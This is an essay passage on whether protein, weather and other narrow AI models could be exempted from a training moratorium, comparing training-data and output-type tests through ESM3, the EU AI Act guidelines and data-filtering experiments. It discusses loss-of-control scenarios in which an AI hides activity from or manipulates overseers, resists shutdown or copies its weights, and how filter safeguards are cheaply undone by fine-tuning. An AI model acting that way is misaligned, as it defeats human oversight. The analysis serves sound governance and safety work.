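# Training Data and Output Type as Tests for Exempting Narrow AI from a Training Moratorium

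## What the two exemption criteria say and what they are for

A training moratorium is a legal halt on training AI models above some limit, usually set in computing operations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a worldwide halt that lasts until researchers have good grounds to think that progress can resume without catastrophe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) outlines a bill that would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who want such a halt mostly don't object to software that predicts the shapes of proteins, forecasts the weather or reads medical scans. They therefore tend to support a narrow AI exemption, which lets developers train specialised models despite the moratorium. The exemption needs a test that an official can apply to a particular model.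 The two tests that recur are the data-domain criterion, which exempts a model based on the kind of data it was trained on, and the output-modality criterion, which exempts a model based on the kind of output it can produce.

Suppose a moratorium limits training to 10^24 operations, and a laboratory asks permission to train a protein model somewhat larger than ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024 for predicting and designing proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest version of ESM3 took 1.07×10^24 operations to train, on 2.78 billion natural proteins. The researchers used it to make a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one, a difference they equate with over 500 million years of natural evolution. The laboratory's new model would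 exceed the limit, but it would be useless for writing an email or running a company. Should the official grant the permit, and what should they check first?

### Why the limits count operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, the total for most current models is six times the number of weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) times the number of tokens (the pieces into which a program cuts the training data). For each token, the network uses two operations per weight to make a prediction, and the training program uses about four more to correct the network. ESM3's largest version has 98 billion weights, so its reported total implies about 1.8 trillion tokens. The training set held 771 billion distinct tokens, so the network went through its data a little more than twice.

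Campaigners for a halt care about capabilities, and use the number of training operations (FLOP) only as a proxy for them. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours a halt, explains that nobody can know what a model is capable of until it has been trained, when it may be too late to contain. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run before it starts. Inspectors also have a fair chance of checking the figure, because large runs need conspicuous hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would need two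 years to reach that number.

Whether anyone needs an exemption depends on where the compute limit is set. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and the small subset with compute estimates ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. None of those would exceed a limit of 10^25, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A limit of 10^24 would affect a handful at most. A lower limit would affect more, and the limit can be expected to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Unless a moratorium also stops that research, a limit of 10^24 would have to drop to roughly 10^23 after two years to restrict the same capability. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*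 estimates that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, used six times that amount.

It is less clear how much science would lose if the official refused. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's own account of its model, reports that the larger versions solve harder design problems than the smaller ones, such as proposing a protein in which particular atoms must sit in particular places. Epoch AI, looking across the field, thinks the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does. Both can be true, and the case for an exemption is stronger for laboratories that already have the data.

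FLOP counts can't distinguish the protein model from a chatbot. The dataset paper *UberWeb* (2026) applies the same rule of thumb to Qwen3-8B, a general language model from Alibaba, and gets 1.7×10^24 FLOP. That is close to ESM3's figure and on the same side of the threshold, so any rule that treats the two models differently has to be based on something other than the size of the training run.

### How such a model is trained and adapted

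Architecture mostly doesn't distinguish narrow AI from large language models. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Biologists* that biological models borrow their architecture and much of their terminology from large language models, which is why EvolutionaryScale can call ESM3 a language model although it produces proteins.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. In a chatbot the tokens are words or fragments of words. In ESM2, a predecessor of ESM3, each of the twenty standard amino acids is a token, so a protein of 300 amino acids becomes a string of 300 tokens. The training program hides some of them, and the network assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at the hidden positions. The penalty for each hidden token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct amino acid. A blind guess among the twenty gives it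 a probability of 5%, for a penalty of about 3.0, while a probability of 90% reduces the penalty to about 0.1. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this for millions of sequences. Many language models are trained the same way, except that they predict the next token instead of filling gaps. Nobody labels the data by hand in either case, and whatever regularities help with the prediction end up in the weights.

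A modality is a type of data, such as text, sound, images or protein sequences. ESM3 handles three modalities (a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure and its function) and turns each into its own set of tokens. So a multimodal model doesn't necessarily have anything to do with language.

Cai and colleagues describe several ways to reuse a pretrained model. Researchers can apply it unchanged, for instance to check whether a mutation makes the model score a protein as implausible. They can feed its internal numerical summaries to a second, much simpler model. Or they can fine-tune it by continuing its training on a small set of examples chosen for one task. Fine-tuning is common enough to matter for the law. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 started from the weights of an earlier model, and 58 of those started from ESM2. Part of a model's ability may therefore come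 from data that its own developer never handled.

### The two tests, stated exactly

The data-domain criterion exempts a model if all its training data come from listed non-linguistic domains, such as protein sequences, weather records or medical images. In the strict form, this condition also applies to the training data of every earlier model from which its weights descend. A model that meets the strict form is called text-free. Natural language here means written or spoken human language, not code, formulas or biological sequences. In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a similar exception for biology models that had never learned from internet text.

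The output-modality criterion exempts any model that cannot produce natural language, whatever data it was trained on. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act similarly treat the ability to generate language as a sign that a model is general-purpose (Qureshi, Griffith et al., *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, 2026).

An official could apply either test before training starts, as with a FLOP threshold, because the dataset and the list of tokens the model can emit both exist by then. Cai and colleagues observe that ESM2 cannot score a change in DNA because its vocabulary contains only amino acids.

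One test applies to a model's training data and the other to its output, so a model can pass one and fail the other. The table sorts four real models by whether they were trained on written text and whether they produce language.

| | Written text in training | No written text in training |
|---|---|---|
| Produces natural language | ChatNT: links a DNA model to a language model and answers questions in English | GSLM: learned from recorded speech without transcripts, and continues a spoken prompt aloud |
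| Produces no natural language | CLIP: learned from captioned pictures, and outputs lists of numbers for matching pictures with captions | ESMC: learned from protein sequences, and outputs numerical descriptions of proteins |

ChatNT, one of several systems Cai and colleagues describe in which a biological model feeds its signals into a language model, fails both tests. ESMC, which the research organisation Biohub presents as a model of protein biology, passes both. The two criteria give different results for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of English captions and released in 2021. CLIP doesn't output text, so it passes the output-modality criterion, but its training captions make it fail the data-domain criterion.

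GSLM, a research model from Facebook, belongs in the top right corner only because the column heading says "written text". If the rule says "natural language", speech counts, GSLM moves to the left, and it is hard to name a replacement, since a network can learn English only from English data. In practice, nearly every model that passes a strict data-domain test will also pass the output-modality test, but many models, such as CLIP, pass only the output-modality test. Requiring both tests is therefore almost the same as requiring the data-domain test alone.

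ESM3 is harder to classify than ESMC. Qureshi and colleagues write that it receives no human-language input at any stage, but its tokens for a protein's function stand for sets of keywords taken from descriptions that biologists wrote in English. A model could not learn to converse from these tokens. Still, a rule that barred all natural language would give a strict official grounds to refuse the permit.

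### Two dangers, and two standards for judging a test

People support a moratorium for different reasons, and a test may suit some of those reasons better than others. Barnett and Scher distinguish loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity while pursuing goals at odds with human interests, from misuse, in which malicious or careless people do catastrophic harm with AI. Loss of control is a danger of general agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps and in many domains. Misuse doesn't require an agent, because a tool that does only one thing can be enough if that thing is sufficiently hazardous and the user can supply whatever else is needed to cause the harm.

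A protein model might pose very little of one danger and appreciably more of the other. Qureshi and colleagues divided the path from hostile intent to a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call the judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think present biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 95% of the frontier language models in its database but on only 1.4% of the other biological models.

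Much of this danger comes from models below the limit. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download, and attribute the 1.07×10^24 FLOP to it, but Hayes and colleagues give that number for the largest version. The smallest has 1.4 billion weights, and by the rule of thumb a full pass over all 771 billion tokens would have taken about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the limit in the laboratory's case, so its developer would not have needed an exemption. A moratorium based on FLOP is a poor way to control small hazardous tools, with or without exemptions, and the exemption criteria should be judged only on the large models they let through.

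How serious a wrong exemption is depends on which danger worries one most. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive the catastrophes people might cause using AI, and that an AI takeover would be far harder to reverse. On that view, exempting a hazardous protein model is a serious error that other laws might repair, whereas an exemption for a general agent defeats the purpose of the halt. Someone who mainly fears an engineered epidemic may well be more alarmed by the protein model.

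The criteria have to meet two standards, one of which is that they exempt harmless models but not dangerous ones. A test would fail this standard if it exempted a planning agent because the agent had learned only from video. It would also fail if it banned a weather model because the model's training files contained some English place names. This second error does less harm, but delayed medicines and worse storm forecasts also lead to deaths.

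The other standard is resistance to evasion, or how much compute, money and time a developer would need, and how much risk of discovery it would run, to pass the test and still obtain a general model. Even a test that sorted every existing model correctly could fail here, because developers built those models with no moratorium to get around. Suppose that a company trains an exempt model with 5×10^24 FLOP and then trains it on language with another 10^22. If the result is as able as a general model of the same total size, evasion has added only 0.2% to the compute, and the moratorium no longer restrains anyone. If the non-linguistic training contributes nothing to general ability, the company has gained only what 10^22 FLOP of language training would have given it anyway. Where a given kind of data falls between these cases depends on cross-modal transfer, meaning how much abilities learned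 from one kind of data help with another. Resistance to evasion also depends on whether inspectors would notice the language stage, which on MIRI's figures would occupy those sixteen H100 chips for about a week.

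## The case for exempting models that never learned from human text

Besides facts, a model trained on human writing learns how people reason and what they want, how computers work, and that it is itself a program somebody may switch off. A model that has learned little of this should stay useful in its own field for longer before it becomes dangerous in general. This is the case for exempting text-free models, and it doesn't assume that biology is harmless.

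### One possible exception to a total ban

Yudkowsky's essay, published in TIME on 29 March 2023, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He added that if he could write any law he liked, he might make one exception, for AIs meant only for work on biology and biotechnology, provided that they were "not trained on text from the internet" and that developers stopped before the models began to talk or plan. If the exception complicated the issue at all, he would drop it and shut everything down.

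This is stricter than the data-domain criterion because it also depends on whether the model has begun to plan. An official could check the data before training but could check for planning only by testing the model during training. It is looser because "text from the internet", read literally, would not rule out training on a library of scanned biology textbooks. Yudkowsky raised the idea tentatively, in one sentence of a longer argument, and gave no reason for singling out text. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025), from the institute he co-founded, gives several reasons.

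### MIRI's reasoning about medicine

The note begins by supposing that all frontier AI research takes place in one international project, that every other project is illegal, and that the directors must stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI advises such a project to shut down, then describes how MIRI would proceed if it had no choice but to try.

The argument starts from the idea that everything an AI has to know adds to the danger, but some subjects add more than others. MIRI guesses that the subjects that make an AI dangerous soonest include programming, AI research, human psychology and the prediction of individual people. It adds game theory and decision theory, which an AI could use to think about conflicts and its own long-term goals. Today's language models learn all of these as part of learning about the world in general. A sufficiently powerful AI could work out programming for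 itself, as humanity did, but one that had studied programming would become dangerous sooner.

Excluding internet text isn't enough for this exemption, because scientific papers are human writing too. MIRI objects that they often mention a wider world, and that their level of detail reveals facts about the people who wrote them. For example, a paper might include the sentence "To our surprise, the compound shrank tumours in eleven of forty mice, and a larger trial now deserves funding." The sentence is about mice, but a model that learns to predict sentences like it will also learn that there are people who form expectations, run experiments and compete for money.

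MIRI's remedy is to have a weak AI, one too limited to be a threat, read the papers and restate their medical content in a special-purpose language. The translation would keep the compound, the dose and the number of mice, but leave out expressions of surprise and appeals for money. Developers would then train a new AI on the restated facts alone. A regulator would have to decide whether that AI inherits anything from the language model that prepared its data. With luck, the project might find cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before the first warning sign appeared. MIRI means the kind of sign that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, already showed routinely.

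MIRI doesn't claim that the new AI would be safe. It calls the facts of medicine "shadows cast by a larger world", and expects any AI that gets good enough at explaining those facts to start reasoning about the world behind them. An AI that studied clinical trial results might notice, for example, that disappointing results are oddly rare, and infer that somebody chooses which results to report. A system that keeps improving at medicine will eventually become more generally intelligent. The project would therefore have to give up at the first warning sign, rather than patch the AI until the sign disappeared, as MIRI believes the industry normally does. MIRI says it could count on one or two hands the people it would trust to run such a project, and it would prefer that nobody tried.

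This makes the note awkward support for an exemption. A permit scheme would license many laboratories, most of them run by people whom MIRI doesn't trust, whereas the note describes a single hypothetical project with no rivals and no deadline. But its claim about timing still applies: a model trained without human text should become very useful in its field before it becomes generally dangerous. If that is right, an official can permit models up to some size with little worry. However, the official can't determine that size from the list of training data or the FLOP count.

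### Earlier arguments against teaching AI about people

The idea predates the present campaign for a halt. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into designs that work without human models, meaning a system's learned picture of what people want, approve of or do.

The main argument for this exemption is that people can judge an AI's work more reliably when the AI knows nothing about them. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and human reviewers decide whether the design is good. If the AI knows a great deal about transit but nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. Their approval is weaker evidence if the AI also knows what they like.

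A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the reviewers' approval becomes as evidence that a design is good. If half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, then 90% of the designs they pass are good. If the AI then learns to present bad designs in the way reviewers like, so that 80% of the bad ones pass, that share falls to 53%, even though the AI is no worse at transit design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

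Knowledge of people can also make a mistake in the system more harmful, because an AI that goes wrong can hide its activity or manipulate its overseers much more easily if it has a good psychological model of them. Since people pursue goals, a system that predicts people may also come to contain parts that pursue goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a small amount of risk. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated environment to be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. A rule that banned only text would still allow training on years of footage of people going about their lives.

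Kumar and Garrabrant raise several objections themselves. It isn't obvious how to use a very capable system that knows nothing about human wants, since a machine that proves theorems doesn't by itself make the future better. Some problems, such as transit, are hard to state without describing people, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. The worry about usefulness mostly doesn't apply to a protein model, because biologists can say exactly what they want from it and test the result in a laboratory. Its training data still reveals something about people, since the proteins in a database depend on which organisms people chose to study, but only an exceptionally capable model could learn much about humanity from that.

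Rohin Shah of DeepMind raised a deeper objection in a conversation with Garrabrant, published as a transcript in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). If people supervise how an AI reasons, and don't just mark its results, the AI will learn about people from the supervision. Keeping it ignorant of people therefore rules out this kind of oversight, which Shah thought could make it much safer. He also argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on the task its developers give it, and less on where the training feedback comes from.

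Garrabrant was more pessimistic about oversight. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of telling a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. That difficulty is probably the best argument for the data-domain criterion, because an inspector of a text-free model would only have to detect whether it models people, not why. Shah wasn't persuaded to change research priorities, but still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which is roughly what a narrow AI exemption would do.

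In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model should be far less able to trick people. But Hubinger thought that the most capable STEM models would probably still develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that a model confined to its subject might build another model that wasn't. STEM AI also couldn't help with research on making AI do what people intend, so it might produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Under a moratorium, that technology could include cheaper chips, which would weaken enforcement that relies on chips being scarce and expensive.

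One reader of the proposal conjectured that valuable science needs a human perspective, so STEM AI would either end up modeling people or be bad at science. ESM3's new fluorescent protein is evidence against the claim that all valuable science needs that perspective. But it is an easy case, because checking whether a protein glows is simple.

Yudkowsky, MIRI and Hubinger all combine the restriction on training data with some monitoring of what the model is becoming. Yudkowsky would stop before the model plans, MIRI would stop at the first warning sign, and Hubinger would keep inspecting the model's internal workings. A legislator who cites them in favour of the data-domain criterion alone would therefore leave out the monitoring.

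### What happens when developers leave out one topic

None of these arguments came with an experiment. The closest experiment used language models whose developers removed a single subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, some with and some without documents related to dangerous biology. For safety, they used a proxy, a body of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless itself. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

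The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on the missing subject, and scored at chance level when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after the model has learned it, generally fail within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly disabled one of the best of these safeguards, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

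That is a big improvement, but the earlier standard was low. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very many. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The dataset they used for the attacks, with its accompanying tests, cost its creators over $200,000.

The filter offered no protection when somebody supplied the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filter had kept facts out of the weights, but the models could still use a passage they were given. A protein model can't process English, so nobody can give it the missing information that way. In this respect, leaving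 all language out of the training data is better than leaving out one topic, at least until someone connects the protein model to a language model.

The project is also relevant to whether an official could enforce a rule about data. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and worked on the study, was tired of hearing that training sets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than 1% as much compute as training. Goldman also quotes OpenAI's statement that it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weights model. Finding English in a file of protein sequences should be easier than either job, because the inspector doesn't have to decide which biology is dangerous.

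### Later experiments, and the price of undoing a filter

Two results from 2026 make filtering look stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of language models while leaving the rest of biology in. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. With token removal, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. With document removal, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for an exemption that concerns only large models.

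Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by periodically interrupting pretraining to make their model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-weight version then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone. A regulator could conceivably ask developers to suppress language in exempt models in the same way, but *DETER* tested the method on only one subject within a language model, and it may not work on language ability as a whole.

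Rathi and Radford also cite a 2019 case as a warning. GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from scattered quotations. Scientific datasets contain a lot of stray English in labels, notes and captions, so a strict data-domain test would need a careful filter. The comparison slightly exaggerates the danger, because GPT-2 could build on the English it had already learned, while a protein model has no related language to start from.

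The least encouraging result is also the most relevant here, because it concerns models trained without text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ESM2 with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering again worked better in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance almost completely.

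Undoing the filter cost between $47 and $79 in chip time in the most expensive case. Pretraining the largest model took about 5.7×10^21 FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, and undoing the filter took between 0.25% and 0.4% of that. Maiwald and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *Deep Ignorance* and estimate that anyone who already had a suitable dataset could reverse its safeguard for less than $100.

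### From a missing topic to a missing language

The 7,000-fold slowdown and the $79 bill come from filtered models, which still learn the material related to what was removed, so neither figure should be read as a forecast for a model that has never seen language. The protein models trained without viruses had still learned a great deal about proteins, which probably helps explain why adding the viral ones cost so little. A protein model that had to learn English would have much less to build on, so the experiments may well understate how hard it would be to teach.

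Teaching an exempt model English would also be easier than the results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The attacker they worry about needs expert material on an obscure subject and might struggle to find it, whereas someone teaching a model English can download more text than the model could ever use. That removes the cost of the dataset, which they thought might be the main obstacle, and leaves only the compute and the risk of discovery.

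Filtering may also reduce only some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic or other harmful text hasn't reliably made models better behaved, and in some experiments made them easier to attack. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not on propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A data rule can presumably keep out knowledge of programming or psychology. A tendency to deceive overseers or resist being shut down, which matters most to those who fear a loss of control, might be more like toxicity. A filtered chatbot's score on virology questions is poor evidence about whether a model without language could have such tendencies at all.

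By the same rule of thumb, each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3×10^22 FLOP to train, and none could compete with other open models of its size. The owner of an exempt protein model would need roughly that much compute for language training to get a mediocre chatbot if the scientific pretraining didn't help, and less if it did. None of the filtering experiments measured whether it would help.

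## The case for exempting models that cannot produce language

An official applying the output-modality criterion only has to know what a model can produce, while the data-domain criterion requires knowing everything the model learned from. The European Union already uses a test of this kind to decide which developers must document their models and, for the most powerful models, manage the risks. It doesn't use the test to forbid any training.

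### The European rule, paragraph by paragraph

The EU's AI Act places these duties on companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market. It defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which doesn't make clear to developers which models qualify. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, decided that it couldn't list all the relevant tasks, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a simpler test.

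Under paragraph 17, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion", meaning that it is evidence but not proof. Developers use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be. The Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check because so many developers have to classify their own models.

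In paragraph 19, the Commission explains that it covers models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." It admits that image and video generators usually do less, but includes them because users can request almost any picture with a text prompt. The EU rule therefore covers more models than a test based only on whether a model outputs language, which would exempt image generators if the words they can draw inside pictures don't count.

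Two footnotes broaden the criterion further. One counts speech as audio, so a model that produces only speech still generates language. The other counts code as text, so a model that writes only code also meets the criterion if it is large enough. A moratorium that exempted every model without natural language would exempt that model. MIRI lists programming among the subjects likely to make an AI dangerous soonest, so drafters of a moratorium have good reason to copy the footnote on code.

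Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality. The Commission applies the criterion and these exceptions to ten hypothetical models, and it assumes that the specialised ones can do only the task in question.

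| What the model does | Training FLOP | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of internet text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Generates text, but only for a narrow range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
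| Fills in damaged parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Composes songs from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Makes sound effects, including poor speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

Six of the nine excluded models meet the criterion and are excluded only because they are narrow. The output condition by itself excludes two, the game player and the weather model. The Commission presumably picked awkward cases on purpose, so these proportions are weak evidence about real models, but they show how much the rule depends on someone's judgement of what counts as narrow.

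The sound-effects model can produce words, but the Commission notes that its output doesn't stay consistent over a brief conversation. A regulator who needed a practical test for language could start by checking whether a model can hold a short conversation. That test would exempt a medical scanner that prints "benign" or "malignant" under a picture.

### What the Commission changed before publication

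The EU AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, proposed an earlier version in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), which opened in April. The Office would presume that a model was general-purpose if it was over a limit of 10^22 FLOP and could generate text or images, unless there was evidence to the contrary. That evidence could include the modality or other characteristics of the training data. The draft therefore combined the two exemption criteria, since the presumption depended on output type and training data could help rebut it.

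The Commission raised the limit tenfold because the lower figure was based on models from academics and research nonprofits, which it decided were not typical of the developers the Act is meant for. It also changed how it treated speech and code. Under the draft, the presumption did not apply to a model trained only on speech unless the model did well on benchmarks. It did apply to a model trained only on code, but the draft suggested that the developer could rebut it because coding is a narrow task. The final guidelines cover speech directly and leave out the code example. A developer could still make the argument about code under paragraph 20, but a model that can write any program can get a computer to do almost anything, so it would be strange to call it narrow.

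The table's example of a model that sharpens photographs shouldn't meet the criterion as finally worded, because paragraph 17 now refers to images made from text and this model starts from another image. The Commission probably carried the example over from the draft without adjusting it.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the criterion in place. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives it as 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or audio. The law firm dates the Commission's guidelines to 2026, but the guidelines themselves are dated 18 July 2025.

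### Why test the output

The most practical argument for an output test is that an inspector can apply it to the finished model. The inspector doesn't need the training data, which may be secret, enormous or already deleted, or the developer's word about what it contained. If a model outputs only amino acid sequences, its short list of output tokens shows this. The test also works when nobody has properly recorded a model's history, which is useful because many biological models start from the weights of earlier ones.

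An output test would also allow stray English in scientific data, such as the place names in a weather model's files. Even a model trained on the full text of medical papers would pass if it produced only molecular structures. In MIRI's imagined medical project, a weak AI had to restate those papers first. A laboratory under an output test could skip that step, and would presumably get a more useful model because the model could learn from everything in the papers.

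The larger argument is that a model that cannot produce language has fewer ways to act in the world. People use language to instruct computers and to instruct and persuade each other, and most office work on a computer consists of reading and writing text or code. If a large protein model somehow acquired a goal of its own, it couldn't ask an employee for a password, argue with the engineer who wants to switch it off, or write a program that copies its weights to another machine. It could still design a harmful protein, but somebody would have to make it. These limits matter a great deal to people who fear loss of control more than misuse.

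The output test limits what a model can do with its knowledge, whereas the data-domain criterion tries to limit the knowledge itself. CLIP, for example, learned a good deal about the world from its captions, but it can only return lists of numbers. The knowledge is still in the weights, however, and somebody else may find a way to use it.

The strength of the larger argument depends on whether language is special. The European Commission asserts in paragraph 19 that it is, but cites no experiment there. The claim is hard to dispute as a description of the models that existed in 2025, since no weather model or chess program could do anything like the range of tasks that a chatbot could. But those programs had narrow training as well as narrow output, so their limitations don't show that narrow output was the cause. The evidence would be better if someone trained a model on everything a chatbot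 learns from, removed its ability to write, and found that it could no longer do much.

### Is a protein a sentence?

Training the largest version of ESM3 took about ten times the EU's compute limit, so it meets the compute condition. It produces amino acid sequences and three-dimensional structures, not images or video from text. Whether it meets paragraph 17 therefore depends on whether those sequences are "language", which is undefined.

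Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the Commission could count large biological models as generating language. Hopkins, who advises on health security at Johns Hopkins University, wants the Act to cover these models because someone might use them to do harm. The guidelines refer to models that "generate language" without specifying human language, and "natural language" appears only in the examples, which are not presented as complete. ESM3 reads and writes strings of amino acids whose combinations carry meaning, as combinations of words do. On this reading, the Commission would only have to confirm that biological languages count.

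The same reading would cover Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, and xTrimoPGLM-100B, if Epoch AI's compute estimate for it is right. The reading would be hard to limit, because chemists write molecules as strings of letters and chess players record games in much the same way. Yet the Commission has already said that a chess model doesn't generate language. If a moratorium used this reading, the models that the exemption is meant to protect would be among the first to lose it.

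Qureshi and colleagues, who also want the EU to regulate ESM3, think the guidelines leave little room for the idea. They point out that paragraph 19 mentions speech and describes abilities tied to human language, such as communicating with people. Their reading seems right. The Commission singled out language because nothing else gives a model such a wide range of abilities, and that reason makes no sense if every string of symbols counts as a language.

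Hopkins also suggests, relying on paragraph 20, that ESM3 might fail the criterion and still be general-purpose because it is so versatile within biology. It stores a great deal of knowledge about proteins and reasons across their sequence, structure and function, which resembles the European Commission's description of what language models do. The Commission gave this view some support in an earlier set of answers, where it said that a model can have significant generality within a single modality, or when its developers made it particularly good at several tasks in one field.

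Qureshi and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether versatility within one field is enough to make a model general. One recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the law, suggests that models with at least a billion weights and a large amount of training data should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 is over that size. But another recital lists text, audio, images and video as the typical outputs of such models. ESM3 also looks like the guidelines' example of a model of "physical systems", though the Commission excludes that model only if it can do nothing else.

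On this reading, officials would have to judge each model separately. ESM3 can design new proteins, predict their shapes and describe their functions, so it would have a fair chance of qualifying as general-purpose, while a model that only predicts shapes normally would not. Hopkins would also include some narrow biological models because their outputs make good inputs for other models. A program that designs viral genomes could supply them to a model that predicts how dangerous they are. That test would make much ordinary scientific software general-purpose too. Hopkins would rather have the Commission publish criteria for biological generality than decide case by case, since developers might never bring their models to it.

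The two readings also differ on small models. The smallest ESM3 model, which anyone can download, probably took well under 10^23 FLOP to train, so calling proteins a language would probably not be enough to cover it. Paragraph 20 could cover it because that paragraph sets no minimum amount of compute.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could designate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and preferably revise the guidelines as well. They also discuss a slower remedy, which is to amend the Act so that the Commission can act on a model's systemic risk without first showing that the model is general. The Act already lists biological sequences among the criteria for judging that risk, but the Commission can apply those criteria only to models it has classified as general-purpose. A moratorium would also benefit from treating risk and generality separately. If another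 law dealt with hazardous biology, regulators could control a protein model without treating it as a language model.

### From paperwork to permission

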